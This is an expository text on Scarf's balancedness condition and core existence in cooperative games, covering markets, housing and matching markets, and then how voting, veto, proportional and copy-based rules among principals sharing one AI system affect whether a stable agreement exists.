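In some classes of games, a single argument verifies Scarf's condition for every balanced collection. For example, if players trade divisible goods, they can average what they would receive in the different coalitions. If the goods are indivisible, the average might give someone half a house, so the argument also needs a way to round it to whole objects.

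### Averaging divisible goods

Scarf applied his theorem to market economies, and Shapley gave a version with a short proof. Each player $i$ starts with a bundle of goods $a^i$. She has a set $C^i$ of bundles she could end up with and a set $Y^i$ of productions she could carry out. A production lists what it makes as positive amounts and what it uses up as negative amounts. Both sets are closed, bounded and convex, and each player can reach some bundle in $C^i$ by herself. A coalition $S$ can give its members the bundles $x^i$ if

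$$\sum_{i \in S} x^i = \sum_{i \in S} a^i + \sum_{i \in S} y^i$$

for some productions $y^i$ in $Y^i$. In a pure exchange economy, all the productions are zero.

Each player also has a continuous, quasi-concave utility function $U^i$. Quasi-concavity means that, for any utility level, the bundles giving her at least that utility form a convex set. An average of several bundles is then at least as good for her as the worst of them. Any increasing rescaling of $U^i$ preserves quasi-concavity, so this property depends on her preferences and not on how we measure utility.

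Shapley's theorem states that the resulting game is balanced. To prove it, take a balanced collection with weights $\lambda_S$ and a payoff vector $u$ that all its coalitions can secure. In coalition $S$, player $i$ receives some bundle $x^i_S$ with $U^i(x^i_S) \ge u_i$ and carries out some production $y^i_S$. Now define

$$x^i = \sum_{S \ni i} \lambda_S\, x^i_S, \qquad y^i = \sum_{S \ni i} \lambda_S\, y^i_S.$$

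The weights of player $i$'s coalitions sum to 1, so these are weighted averages. By convexity, $x^i$ is in $C^i$ and $y^i$ is in $Y^i$. By quasi-concavity, $U^i(x^i) \ge u_i$. It remains to check that the players together have the resources for this plan:

$$\sum_{i \in N} (x^i - y^i) = \sum_S \lambda_S \sum_{i \in S} (x^i_S - y^i_S) = \sum_S \lambda_S \sum_{i \in S} a^i = \sum_{i \in N} a^i.$$

The first equality groups the terms by coalition, and the second holds because each coalition uses only its own resources. The third holds because each player's weights sum to 1, so her starting bundle counts once. The grand coalition can therefore secure $u$. Any coalition of traders is an economy of the same kind, so the game among its members is balanced too.

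We can turn the three-player cycle into a market of this type. Player 1 owns a kilo of apples, player 2 a kilo of bread and player 3 a kilo of cheese. No player values the good she owns. Player 1 values the bread at 2 and the cheese at 1, player 2 values the cheese at 2 and the apples at 1, and player 3 values the apples at 2 and the bread at 1. Smaller amounts are worth proportionally less. If players 1 and 2 swap everything they own, they get 2 and 1 respectively. Players 2 and 3 get the same payoffs from a full swap, in that order, and so do players 3 and 1.

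The three pairs with weight $1/2$ support $(1,1,1)$, so the grand coalition must be able to match that vector. Averaging gives player 1 half a kilo of bread from her trade with player 2 and half a kilo of cheese from her trade with player 3. Player 2 gets half the cheese and half the apples, and player 3 gets half the apples and half the bread. This uses up each good exactly and gives everyone 1.5. In the original cycle, the grand coalition needed a separate joint project to reach $(1,1,1)$, but here trade among all three is enough. The averaged plan need not be in the core, and in this market it isn't, because everyone gets 2 if player 1 takes all the bread, player 2 all the cheese and player 3 all the apples.

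### Economies without convexity

The proof uses convexity to show that each player can accept her average bundle. Without convexity, the core can be empty. Suppose three people each own a boat and a can of fuel, and have money to pay one another. A boat needs one can of fuel just to reach the fishing ground and return. Its catch is proportional to the fuel it uses from a second can, up to a value of 1 for the whole can, and any more fuel is useless. Any two owners can put their cans in one boat and share a catch worth 1, but all three together still cannot catch more than 1. This is the game in which any two players can take a single prize, which has an empty core.

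Each pair can give both its members $1/2$ if one takes all the fuel and pays the other $1/2$. Suppose player 1 takes the fuel when paired with player 2, player 2 when paired with player 3, and player 3 when paired with player 1. Player 1 then has two cans and pays $1/2$ in one pair, and has no fuel and receives $1/2$ in the other. On average she has one can and pays nothing. That is what she started with, and it is worth 0 to her. The total resources balance, but her average bundle is worse for her than either of the bundles being averaged.

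The problem becomes less serious as more owners join. If the number of owners $n$ is odd, the pairs' demands add up to at least $n/2$, but the whole fleet can catch only $(n-1)/2$. The shortfall is always $1/2$, so it shrinks per owner as $n$ grows. With 101 owners, an equal division gives each about 0.495. The members of a pair that leaves get 0.5 each, so if leaving reduces each owner's catch by even 0.005, nobody leaves.

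In *Quasi-Cores in a Monetary Economy with Nonconvex Preferences*, Shapley and Shubik (1966) showed more generally that an exchange economy with enough traders has a solution that no coalition can profitably upset, even if the traders' preferences are not convex. Wooders and Zame (1984) extended the idea beyond markets by proving that large games have nonempty approximate cores under mild assumptions. Both results require many participants, so they do not remove the shortfall in a group of three, which is a sixth of a catch each.

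### The housing market

In 1974 Shapley and Scarf studied a market with indivisible goods and no money. Each of $n$ traders owns one house, wants exactly one, and ranks all the houses. A coalition can redistribute its members' houses among them in any way.

Let $u$ be a payoff vector that every coalition in a balanced collection can secure. For each coalition $S$, choose a redistribution of its members' houses that gives every member $i$ a house worth at least $u_i$ to her. Let $a_{ij}$ be the total weight of the coalitions in which trader $i$ receives trader $j$'s house. Row $i$ sums to 1 because trader $i$ receives one house in each of her coalitions, and the weights of those coalitions sum to 1. Column $j$ also sums to 1 because the coalitions that hand out trader $j$'s house are exactly the ones she belongs to.

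Garrett Birkhoff proved that every nonnegative matrix whose rows and columns sum to 1 is a weighted average of permutation matrices, which have a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. Under a permutation matrix, each trader gets one whole house. If the matrix has positive weight in the average, its 1s appear only where $a_{ij}$ is positive, so each trader gets a house that she received in some coalition. That house is worth at least $u_i$ to her. The grand coalition can therefore secure $u$ by using any permutation with positive weight.

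If we replace the apples, bread and cheese of the earlier market with houses 1, 2 and 3, the three pairs with weight $1/2$ produce

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \frac12 \begin{pmatrix} 0&1&0\\0&0&1\\1&0&0 \end{pmatrix} + \frac12 \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&1\\1&0&0\\0&1&0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first permutation gives every trader her favourite house and a payoff of 2. The second gives every trader her second choice and a payoff of 1, so under both permutations each trader gets at least her payoff in $(1,1,1)$.

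We can find such a permutation by rounding. A row or column that sums to 1 cannot contain exactly one fraction, so from any fraction we can move to another in the same column, then to another in the same row, and so on until the path closes into a loop. If we alternately raise and lower the entries around the loop by the same amount, every row and column total stays the same. We increase this amount until some entry reaches 0 or 1, then repeat with a new loop until no fractions are left. In the example, the loop passes through all six fractions, and one shift of $1/2$ produces one of the two permutations.

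David Gale found a simpler way to reach a core allocation in this market, called top trading cycles. Every trader points to the owner of her favourite house. Following the pointers eventually leads back to someone already visited, so there is at least one cycle. The traders in it exchange houses and leave, and the remaining traders repeat the procedure with the remaining houses. Traders who leave in the first round get their favourite houses, so they cannot gain by joining a blocking coalition. Traders who leave in the second round could do better only with a house taken in the first, so they cannot gain either, and the same reasoning applies to later rounds.

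The core of this market is never empty when every member of a blocking coalition must gain. Roth and Postlewaite (1977), in *Weak Versus Strong Domination in a Market with Indivisible Goods*, pointed out that some core allocations still leave traders able to gain by trading again. Their example corresponds to ours if we change it so that trader 3 would rather keep her own house than take house 2. If traders 1 and 2 swap houses, no coalition can block the result. Trader 1 has her favourite house, and traders 2 and 3 cannot both gain without her, because trader 3 would give up her own house only for house 1, which trader 1 owned before the swap. But trader 2 owns house 1 after the swap, so she and trader 3 can then exchange houses and both gain. Roth and Postlewaite proved that every such market also has a core allocation that leaves no further profitable trades.

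### Adding money to the housing market

Top trading cycles are hard to extend beyond simple housing markets, but the rounding argument still works when traders have money. Quinzii's *Core and Competitive Equilibria with Indivisibilities* (1984) studies markets where each trader $i$ starts with an amount of money $w_i$ and at most one house, and nobody wants more than one house. Each trader's utility is continuous and nondecreasing in money, but it needs no other special form.

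For a payoff vector $u$, let $m_{ij}$ be the least money that trader $i$ needs, together with the house of trader $j$, to reach $u_i$. If $j$ started without a house, then $i$ gets only the money. Coalition $S$ can secure $u$ if it can redistribute its houses so that the money its members need is no more than the money they have. With the weights $a_{ij}$ defined as before, averaging over the coalitions gives

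$$\sum_{i,j} a_{ij} m_{ij} \;\le\; \sum_S \lambda_S \sum_{i \in S} w_i = \sum_{i \in N} w_i.$$

By Birkhoff's theorem, the left side is a weighted average of the money needed under different permutations. At least one of these permutations requires no more than the average, so the traders can afford it. Some of the others may be too expensive, whereas in a model without money any permutation in the mixture would do.

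Earlier models of such markets separated buyers from sellers. In Quinzii's model, a trader can sell one house and buy another, and the core is still nonempty. If every trader values money and has enough of it, the core allocations are exactly those that market prices can bring about.

### Two-sided matching and roommates

In 1962 Gale and Shapley asked whether men and women who rank one another can always marry so that no two people prefer each other to their partners. We could treat this as a housing market in which each person owns herself, with the added restriction that if person $i$ gets person $j$, then $j$ must get $i$. Birkhoff's theorem does not guarantee a permutation that meets this restriction. Quinzii proved that the game is still balanced when there are two types of people and each person prefers partners of the other type, even if partners can also share money.

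When there is no money, let $a_{ij}$ be the total weight of the coalitions in which $i$ and $j$ are partners, and $a_{ii}$ the weight of those in which $i$ is single. The rows and columns again sum to 1, so we can take any permutation from Birkhoff's mixture. This permutation divides the people into cycles. Someone assigned to herself stays single. Every longer cycle alternates between men and women, so it contains an even number of people, and we can divide it into neighbouring pairs. Each pair are partners in some coalition in the collection, so both get at least their payoffs in $u$.

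For example, suppose players 1 and 3 are on one side of the market and players 2 and 4 on the other. Each of the pairs $\{1,2\}$, $\{2,3\}$, $\{3,4\}$ and $\{4,1\}$ gives 2 to the player named first and 1 to the other. With weight $1/2$ each, the pairs support $(1,1,1,1)$. We can round the weights to get either the matching $\{1,2\}$ and $\{3,4\}$, which gives $(2,1,2,1)$, or the matching $\{2,3\}$ and $\{4,1\}$, which gives $(1,2,1,2)$. Both matchings are stable.

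With three players in the same kind of cycle, the game is a roommate problem, where anyone may pair up with anyone else. The matrix for the three pairs is the one we decomposed for the housing market, and both permutations in that decomposition move all three players around a single cycle. Three traders can pass their houses around a circle, but roommates must be divided into pairs, which leaves one of the three alone with a payoff of 0. As Quinzii explains, the balancedness proof would require writing the matrix as an average of symmetric permutation matrices, which is not always possible.

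In Gale and Shapley's example, four boys must pair up as roommates. Three of them rank one another in a cycle, and all three rank the fourth last. Whoever rooms with the fourth boy wants to leave, and one of the other two is always willing to room with him instead.

When utility is transferable, several kinds of matching game have a nonempty core if and only if a linear programme has a whole-number solution, according to the survey of earlier work in *Market with Two Types of Indivisible Good* (2003). The programme maximises the total value the players can reach when coalitions may have fractional weights. In the cycle with transfers, this maximum is the 4.5 found earlier, but whole pairs give only 3, so the programme has no whole-number solution.

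In two-sided markets, Gale and Shapley's deferred acceptance algorithm also finds a matching in the core directly. Members of one side propose in order of preference, and each member of the other side keeps the best proposal so far and rejects the rest. *Matching markets* notes that versions of the algorithm match medical residents to hospitals and students to public schools in New York City and Boston.

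### Traders who want several objects

The results above require that nobody wants more than one indivisible object. Echenique, Goel and Lee (2022), in *Stable allocations in discrete economies*, studied economies without this restriction, in which the core can be empty even with three traders. In one of their examples, each trader $k$ owns a left shoe $\ell_k$ and a right shoe $r_k$. The table shows the pairs that the traders prefer to their own.

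| | Trader 1 | Trader 2 | Trader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | $\ell_1, r_2$ | $\ell_2, r_3$ | $\ell_1, r_3$ |
| Second choice | $\ell_3, r_1$ | $\ell_2, r_1$ | $\ell_3, r_2$ |

If traders 1 and 2 swap right shoes, trader 1 gets her first choice and trader 2 her second. Traders 2 and 3 can likewise swap right shoes, and traders 3 and 1 can swap left shoes. These trades produce the payoffs of the three-player cycle. No three-way trade gives everyone one of the pairs in the table.

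Rounding fails here because it treats each shoe separately, while the traders care about combinations. With weight $1/2$ on each pair of traders, trader 1 gets half of each of the shoes $\ell_1$, $r_2$, $\ell_3$ and $r_1$. There are four ways to round all the traders' shares to whole shoes, and each leaves someone with her own pair of shoes or a combination she likes even less, such as $\ell_3$ and $r_2$ for trader 1.

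Echenique and colleagues found two classes of economies in which rounding works. In the first, each trader considers every object either acceptable or unacceptable, and her utility is the number of acceptable objects she has. Take a payoff vector $u$ that every coalition in a balanced collection can secure, and let $t_i$ be $u_i$ rounded up to a whole number. Trader $i$'s average shares of acceptable objects add up to at least $t_i$, and all traders' shares of any one object add up to at most 1.

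A trader who doesn't yet have $t_i$ whole objects must have a fractional share of some object, and we raise that share. If others hold the rest of the object, one of them gives up part of her share. If that would leave her short of her own target, we raise her share of another object, and so on. The chain ends at an object with an unassigned share or a trader with something to spare, or it closes into a loop like the one in the housing market. Each round removes at least one fraction. In the end every trader has at least $t_i$ whole acceptable objects, so the grand coalition can secure $u$.

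The other class has several categories, such as houses, cars and boats, and each trader can use at most one object from each. She finds each object either acceptable or not, and her utility is the number of categories in which she has an acceptable object. Rounding now has to enforce a limit within each category. When a trader's shares in one category add up to a full object and she still needs others, the algorithm gives that category a separate row in the matrix, which prevents later shifts from giving her two houses and no car.

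Hervé Moulin introduced economies with categories and asked whether their core could be empty. In 2001, Hideo Konishi, Thomas Quint and Jun Wako gave an example with four traders and an empty core. Echenique and colleagues show that the preferences in this example can arise when traders add up the values of two objects, one from each of two categories. Additive utility is therefore not enough to guarantee a nonempty core, and the proof depends on there being only two grades of object.

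Echenique and colleagues also prove balancedness under a condition called gains from trade, which requires no rounding. Suppose two coalitions can each carry out some trade among their members. The condition says that their union can then give every member at least as much as she gets in her coalition's trade, or in the worse of the two if she belongs to both. If every coalition in a balanced collection can secure a given payoff vector, we can merge the coalitions one at a time until the union includes everyone, and the vector remains feasible at each step. They also assume that no trader is indifferent between two different bundles, and conclude that the core is nonempty.

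The merging argument does not use the balancing weights, which suggests that the gains-from-trade condition is much stronger than Scarf's. Suppose traders 1 and 3 each want only trader 2's object, while trader 2 finds both of theirs acceptable. The pairs $\{1,2\}$ and $\{2,3\}$ can each give their members a payoff of 1, but the three traders cannot all get 1 together, because traders 1 and 3 want the same object. The economy therefore violates the gains-from-trade condition, but it is still balanced, because the rounding argument for acceptable objects covers every balanced collection, and $\{1,2\}$ and $\{2,3\}$ do not form one.

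## How the rules of control over a shared AI affect balancedness

A shared AI system pursues a single objective, so a group that can set this objective can use the whole system, including the parts that others paid for. Traders who leave a market, by contrast, take only the goods they brought. The rules of control determine which groups can set the objective, so changing the rules can turn a balanced game into one with an empty core, even if the people and their preferences stay the same.

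### Principals, objectives and the fallback

A principal is a person or body with a share of control over what an AI system pursues. The players are the $n$ principals, and an outcome is an objective for the system or a lottery over objectives. If nobody sets an objective, a fallback applies, such as an older system or no system, and we set its utility to 0 for everyone. A payoff vector $x$ belongs to $V(S)$ if the coalition $S$, acting without the other principals, can bring about an outcome whose expected utility is at least $x_i$ for each member $i$. Because outcomes can be lotteries, a principal's utilities must now reflect how she weighs risks, so we can no longer transform them by an arbitrary increasing function, but we can still multiply them by a positive number without changing the core.

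This definition assumes that the payoff of $S$ does not depend on how outsiders react. That is reasonable if $S$ sets the only objective of the only system and outsiders cannot influence the outcome in other ways, such as by withholding computing power, switching the system off or running a rival one. If they can, we have to choose how to define what $S$ can achieve. One option is Aumann's α-effectiveness, which counts only what $S$ can guarantee whatever the outsiders do. Scarf proved in 1971 that the core under this definition is nonempty if every player's payoff is continuous and quasi-concave in everyone's actions, a result that *On Existence of alpha-Core Solutions for Games with Finite or Infinite Players* (2022) derives from a more general theorem. Voting rules usually violate these conditions, because payoffs jump when a coalition gets the last vote it needs.

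Most research on several principals sharing one AI concerns how the system should combine their wishes. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies one agent that assists many people with different preferences. An earlier paper of the same name (2020) derived an impossibility result from Allan Gibbard's theorem that any voting procedure with more than two possible outcomes and no dictator sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting her preferences. Fickinger and colleagues avoid this result by letting people first do some of the work themselves, which earns them payoffs and reveals what they want. The robot then maximises the sum of everyone's payoffs.

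According to *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026), a deployed agent with several users needs an explicit rule for resolving conflicts, and training on a single user's wishes doesn't provide one, so models may favour whoever words a request most assertively. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists the developer, the deploying organisation, the operator and the end user as possible principals, and treats whose interests come first as partly a governance choice.

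In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) and *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026), the players who form coalitions are the AI agents themselves. *Optimally Selecting Representative Agents from a Metric Space* (2026) uses Scarf's theorem to study how to choose representatives. Bludov and Musin sketch a game between parties in a parliament, where a set of parties can govern if their combined power reaches the required total, and each party can block certain policies alone.

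The closest use of Scarf's theorem is in Treutlein's *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), which studies compromises between agents who have different values and are in parts of the universe that cannot affect one another. Each agent controls its own resources, so the results apply to principals who can leave with part of a system, but not to votes over a single objective. A brief search found no work that applies Scarf's condition to principals who share one AI, so this section works out the cases below from the definitions.

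### Unanimity

Suppose setting an objective requires everyone's consent. Any coalition smaller than $N$ then gets the fallback, so $V(S)$ contains the vectors that give its members at most 0. Every principal belongs to some coalition in a balanced collection. If the collection does not include $N$, a vector that all its coalitions can secure therefore gives nobody more than 0. The game is then balanced if the whole group can give every principal at least the fallback payoff. It usually can, because the principals can agree to leave the fallback in place.

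This argument holds however much the principals disagree, but stability may rule out very few outcomes. Suppose three principals value the objectives $a$, $b$ and $c$ as follows.

| Objective | Principal 1 | Principal 2 | Principal 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| $b$ | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| $c$ | 1 | 0 | 2 |

These are the payoffs of the three-player cycle. The payoffs from every lottery over the three objectives total 3, so no lottery is better for everyone than another. No lottery gives anyone less than 0. If the fallback is the collapse of the project, worth 0 to everyone, the core contains every lottery, including the one that picks $a$ for certain and leaves principal 3 with nothing.

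A better fallback shrinks the core. If an existing system were worth 0.9 to each principal, only lotteries that give each of them at least 0.9 would be stable. If we draw all the lotteries as points of a triangle, these lotteries cover 3% of its area. But the principals would also gain little from an agreement, since their total value could rise only from 2.7 to 3.

When the core is large, the principals need another way to choose a point in it. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard proposal, maximises the product of the players' gains over their fallbacks. In the example, it gives $(1,1,1)$ when every fallback is 0. If principal 1 alone has a better fallback, worth 0.9 to her, it gives $(1.6, 0.7, 0.7)$. Principals who expect to bargain this way have a reason to improve their own fallback or worsen everyone else's. Treutlein gives a two-player game in which each player gets 3 without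 cooperation. If the players can first commit to threats that take effect when bargaining fails, the Nash solution is $(5.5, 2.75)$, which leaves the second player worse off than without cooperation.

### One veto holder

Suppose principal 1 must consent to any objective, but she needs the consent of only some of the others. A coalition without her gets the fallback. A coalition with her may do better, depending on the rest of the rule.

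This game is balanced if the whole group can reproduce any outcome that a coalition can get while each outsider acts alone. In symbols, the condition is that $x$ is in $V(N)$ whenever $x$ is in $V(S)$ and $x_i \le 0$ for every player $i$ outside $S$.

To prove balancedness, take a balanced collection in which all the weights are positive, and a vector $x$ that every coalition in it can secure. Choose a coalition $S$ in the collection that contains principal 1. If $S$ is the grand coalition, $x$ is in $V(N)$ and we are done. Otherwise, let $i$ be any principal outside $S$. The coalitions that contain principal 1 have a total weight of 1, and $i$ is missing from at least one of them, so

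$$\sum_{T \ni 1,\, i} \lambda_T \;\le\; 1 - \lambda_S \;<\; 1.$$

Since the weights of the coalitions containing $i$ must also sum to 1, she belongs to some coalition without principal 1. That coalition can give her only the fallback, so $x_i \le 0$. This holds for everyone outside $S$, so by assumption the whole group can secure $x$.

In terms of time, anyone who misses an hour with the veto holder has to spend that hour in a coalition that achieves nothing.

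We can also find a core point directly. Among the vectors in $V(N)$ that give everyone else at least 0, we choose one with the highest payoff for principal 1. To block it, a coalition that includes her would have to give her more, but the whole group could reproduce that outcome, which contradicts the choice of the vector. A coalition without her can offer its members only 0, so it cannot improve on what they already get.

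This core point is the veto holder's favourite among the agreements that leave nobody below the fallback, and sometimes it is the only stable outcome. Suppose that in the example principal 1 needs just one partner, and that the two of them can impose any objective or lottery. If principal 2 asks for some probability of $b$ in return for her consent, principal 1 can offer principal 3 the same probability of $c$, which principals 1 and 3 both prefer. Because principals 2 and 3 compete in this way, every lottery except $a$ for certain is blocked by a pair that includes principal 1, whereas under unanimity all the lotteries were stable.

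The assumption about the whole group can fail, because an objective chosen by some principals also affects the others. Suppose the only objectives give $(2, 2, -5)$ and $(2, -5, 2)$, and principal 1 again needs one partner. If we assume that a principal who acts alone gets the fallback, then $\{1,2\}$ and $\{3\}$ support $(2,2,0)$, which the group cannot achieve. The core is empty even with lotteries, because any lottery that gives either objective a positive probability puts principal 2 or principal 3 below 0, and $\{1,2\}$ blocks the fallback. But neither principal 2 nor principal 3 can secure the fallback alone, because principal 1 can proceed with the other. If we count only what each of them can guarantee herself, which is $-5$, both objectives are in the core.

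Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes rules of this type for an international project to develop artificial general intelligence. It is a research note, and its author expects many of the details to be wrong. The United States would have 52% of the votes. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Choosing alignment targets, the basic principles the system should follow, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the nine founding members, although the draft treaty text omits this second condition. The other members would have at most 48% of the votes, so the United States could veto alignment targets but could not set them alone.

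The draft also says that these targets should keep the AI from being loyal to any single country or person. The assumption in the proof fails if a winning coalition can push outsiders below the fallback, and such a limit makes that less likely.

Physical control can override a voting rule. Forethought also wants the project's data centres to have kill switches that the leaders of all founding members can access. If any one founder could use them alone, no group that left out a founder could guarantee itself more than it would get after a shutdown. Under the α reading, the game among the founders would then be a unanimity game with shutdown as the fallback. But a founder who shut the system down would lose its benefits too, so the others might not believe the threat.

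### Majority rule

Suppose now that any two of the three principals can impose any of the objectives $a$, $b$ and $c$, or any lottery over them. A principal alone can guarantee herself only 0, because the other two can choose the objective she likes least.

As in the three-player cycle, each single objective has a pair of principals who block it. Two principals prefer $b$ to $a$, two prefer $c$ to $b$, and two prefer $a$ to $c$. Voting theorists call this pattern a Condorcet cycle.

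An equal lottery over the three objectives gives everyone 1 and looks like a natural compromise. In the three-player cycle, a joint project with these payoffs was stable, because each pair had only one way of working together. Here a pair can use lotteries too. Principals 1 and 2 can choose $a$ with probability $3/4$ and $b$ with probability $1/4$, which gives them

$$\tfrac34 \cdot 2 + \tfrac14 \cdot 0 = 1.5 \quad \text{and} \quad \tfrac34 \cdot 1 + \tfrac14 \cdot 2 = 1.25.$$

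Both gain, so they block $(1,1,1)$.

Scarf's condition fails for the three pairs. If principals 1 and 2 choose $a$ with probability $2/3$ and $b$ with probability $1/3$, each of them gets $4/3$. By symmetry, principals 2 and 3 can get $4/3$ each by mixing $b$ and $c$, and principals 3 and 1 by mixing $c$ and $a$. So every pair can secure its members' payoffs in $(4/3, 4/3, 4/3)$. The whole group cannot achieve this vector, because its entries sum to 4 and the group's payoffs never sum to more than 3.

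Since balancedness is only a sufficient condition, we have to check separately that the core is empty. The best payoffs for principals 1 and 2 lie on the line between $(2,1)$ and $(0,2)$, which has the equation $x_1 + 2x_2 = 4$. A vector in the core gives nobody less than 0, so the pair fails to block it only if $x_1 \ge 2$ or $x_1 + 2x_2 \ge 4$. Doing the same for the other pairs gives three requirements:

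- $x_1 \ge 2$ or $x_1 + 2x_2 \ge 4$
- $x_2 \ge 2$ or $x_2 + 2x_3 \ge 4$
- $x_3 \ge 2$ or $x_3 + 2x_1 \ge 4$

If no principal gets 2, all three inequalities on the right must hold. Adding them gives $3(x_1 + x_2 + x_3) \ge 12$, so the total must be at least 4, which is impossible. If principal 1 gets 2, the outcome must be $a$, and principals 2 and 3 block it with $b$. By the same argument, neither of the others can get 2, so the core is empty.

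The vector $(4/3, 4/3, 4/3)$ is in the fractional core, with weight $1/2$ on each pair, but taking turns does not achieve it. If each pair controlled the system for a third of the time and used its own lottery, every principal would get $4/3$ during two of the turns and $1/3$ during the other, for an average of 1, the same as in the equal lottery.

Lotteries do solve a related problem in the training of language models. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) studies Nash learning from human feedback, a method based on a game in which two models compete to give the response people prefer. If there are only three possible responses and preferences over them form a cycle, no single response is an equilibrium. The equilibrium is a lottery that gives all three a positive probability.

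In our example, the equal lottery is an equilibrium of this kind. If we draw one objective from it and one from any other lottery, and a randomly chosen principal compares the two, each wins half the time. Principals 1 and 2 still block the equal lottery because they choose for themselves, not for the average principal.

Kenjiro Nakamura found how many objectives a voting rule can choose among before such cycles become possible. *On the Existence of the Core of a Characteristic Function Game* (Ishikawa and Nakamura, 1979) extends his theorem to a wider class of games. A winning coalition can impose any outcome, and the Nakamura number is the smallest number of winning coalitions with no member in common. If there are finitely many outcomes, the core is nonempty for all preferences without cycles exactly when some player belongs to every winning coalition or there are fewer outcomes than the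 Nakamura number.

Under majority rule with three principals, any two pairs share a member but all three pairs do not, so the Nakamura number is 3. This guarantees a stable outcome when the principals choose between two objectives, but not when they choose among three. A stricter threshold can raise the number. If a decision needs $q$ of $n$ equal votes, each winning coalition can leave out at most $n - q$ people, so it takes at least $n/(n-q)$ coalitions for everyone to be left out of at least one. With nine voters, a threshold of six gives a Nakamura number of 3, and a threshold of eight gives 9. The guarantee doesn't extend to lotteries over the objectives, because there are infinitely many of them.

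### Control in proportion to size

Balancedness fails under majority rule because any majority can control the entire AI system, just as the full group can. In a market, each coalition's plan uses only its members' goods, so the weighted plans together use every good exactly once. Under majority rule with three members, each pair's plan uses the entire system, so putting weight $1/2$ on each of the three pairs requires one and a half systems.

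A rule that gives each coalition only a share of control avoids this. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) gives a coalition of $|S|$ of the $n$ members control over a probability of $|S|/n$ and counts only what the coalition can get from that share. In our example, a pair would control two thirds of the probability. The lottery with which principals 1 and 2 blocked $(1,1,1)$ would then be worth only 1 and about 0.83 to them, so the block would fail.

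We can show that this rule always gives a balanced game, provided that no objective is worse than the fallback for anyone. Take a balanced collection and a vector $x$ that all its coalitions can secure. Let $Q_S$ be the lottery that coalition $S$ uses to do so, which means that $\frac{|S|}{n}\, u_i(Q_S) \ge x_i$ for each member $i$. The whole group can use each $Q_S$ with probability $\lambda_S |S|/n$. These probabilities sum to 1, as in Shapley's geometric test, and principal $i$ gets

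$$\sum_S \lambda_S \frac{|S|}{n}\, u_i(Q_S) \;\ge\; \sum_{S \ni i} \lambda_S\, x_i = x_i.$$

The inequality omits the coalitions that do not include $i$, whose lotteries give her at least 0. The group can therefore secure $x$. The paper lets a coalition block if at least one member gains and none loses, a looser rule that Scarf's theorem does not cover.

Seats on a committee, unlike shares of probability, cannot be divided. *On the Edge of Core (Non-)Emptiness* (2025) studies committees elected by voters who each approve of some candidates. A group of voters can block a committee if they all prefer another committee that is no larger than the group's proportional share of the seats. The paper cites a result by Peters that, when there are at most eight seats, the voting rule Proportional Approval Voting always gives a committee that no group can block.

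### Leaving with a copy

Another possible rule lets any group of principals leave with a copy of the model. If the copy is of little use without data, computing power or staff that stay behind, a group that leaves does about as well as it would under the fallback, and the game resembles the one under unanimity. If the copy can do everything the shared system could, any group that leaves can do whatever all the principals could do together, as a majority can under majority rule.

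Copying differs from voting because when a group leaves with a copy of the AI, those who stay keep their system. If each copy affects only its owners, the whole group can achieve whatever any partition into smaller groups could by running several copies with different objectives. But if the copies act on the same world, pursuing one group's objective may interfere with another's.

Forethought's proposal uses encryption to restrict leaving. Each of the nine founding members would hold a part of the encrypted model weights, and decrypting them would require two thirds of the founders, or six. Five founders who left together could not decrypt the weights. But three groups of six, each leaving out three founders, with no founder left out twice, form a balanced collection with weight $1/2$ on each group, because every founder belongs to two of them. If the founders split into three equal blocs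 with the preferences in our example, any two blocs could decrypt the model, just as any two principals could set the objective under majority rule. Taken literally, the threshold would also let any six of the other eight founders decrypt the weights without the United States, despite its veto over their release. Those six would still lack the half of the computing power located in the United States.

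In other settings, participants who leave take their data with them. *Fairness in Federated Learning via Core-Stability* (2022) studies participants who train one model together without pooling their data. A coalition can block the shared model by training another on its own data, but its members' utility from the new model is scaled down by the coalition's share of the participants. A small coalition therefore needs a large gain to block. Song and colleagues proved that their game of data exchange between organisations is balanced, so a stable exchange exists.

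When several systems operate side by side, we also have to assume something about how outsiders will respond to a group that leaves. In Treutlein's model, each player chooses how to use her own resources, and her utility is the sum of what all the players' choices contribute to it. He assumes that a coalition expects outsiders to make the choices that are worst for it, among those that would be efficient for some group the outsiders might form. This excludes outright threats. Under this assumption, he uses Scarf's theorem to prove that the core is nonempty. The proof averages each player's choices across a balanced collection, as in a market. It works because players inside a coalition do at least as much for outsiders as the pessimistic assumption allows for.

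If everyone instead expects outsiders to keep pursuing their own goals separately, the core can be empty. In Treutlein's example, players 1 and 2 can each work on a personal goal, which gives 5 to that player and 5 to player 3. They can also work on a shared goal, where each player's effort gives 4 to both of them and nothing to player 3. Player 3 always provides 5 for herself. The payoffs are $(5, 5, 15)$ if everyone acts separately and $(8, 8, 5)$ if players 1 and 2 cooperate.

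Players 1 and 2 have a third option, which would produce $(6, 6, 17)$. This is better for everyone than acting separately, but players 1 and 2 would rather have 8 each. If player 3 expects to get 15 by staying out, a stable agreement must give the players at least $(8, 8, 15)$, which is impossible. If she expects only 5, $(8, 8, 5)$ is stable. The same could happen with copies of an AI system, because two principals who leave together may drop a goal that had benefited a third.

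A nonempty core also does not guarantee that the principals will choose a point in it. In another of Treutlein's examples, players 1 and 2 can secure 5 each by themselves, and $(5, 5, 3)$ is in the core. The Nash bargaining solution gives about $(4.33, 4.33, 5.67)$, so players 1 and 2 would do better to leave. Player 3 gains the most because the others can help her while giving up little, whereas she can do little for them.

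## How compute, lotteries and conflicting objectives affect balancedness

Suppose any group of principals may leave and build its own AI system with the computing power, data and staff its members brought. Whether the game is balanced then depends on how much the principals can do by pooling their resources, and on whether one principal's project harms another. The three-player cycle shows both effects. The thresholds below follow from the definitions and are not published results.

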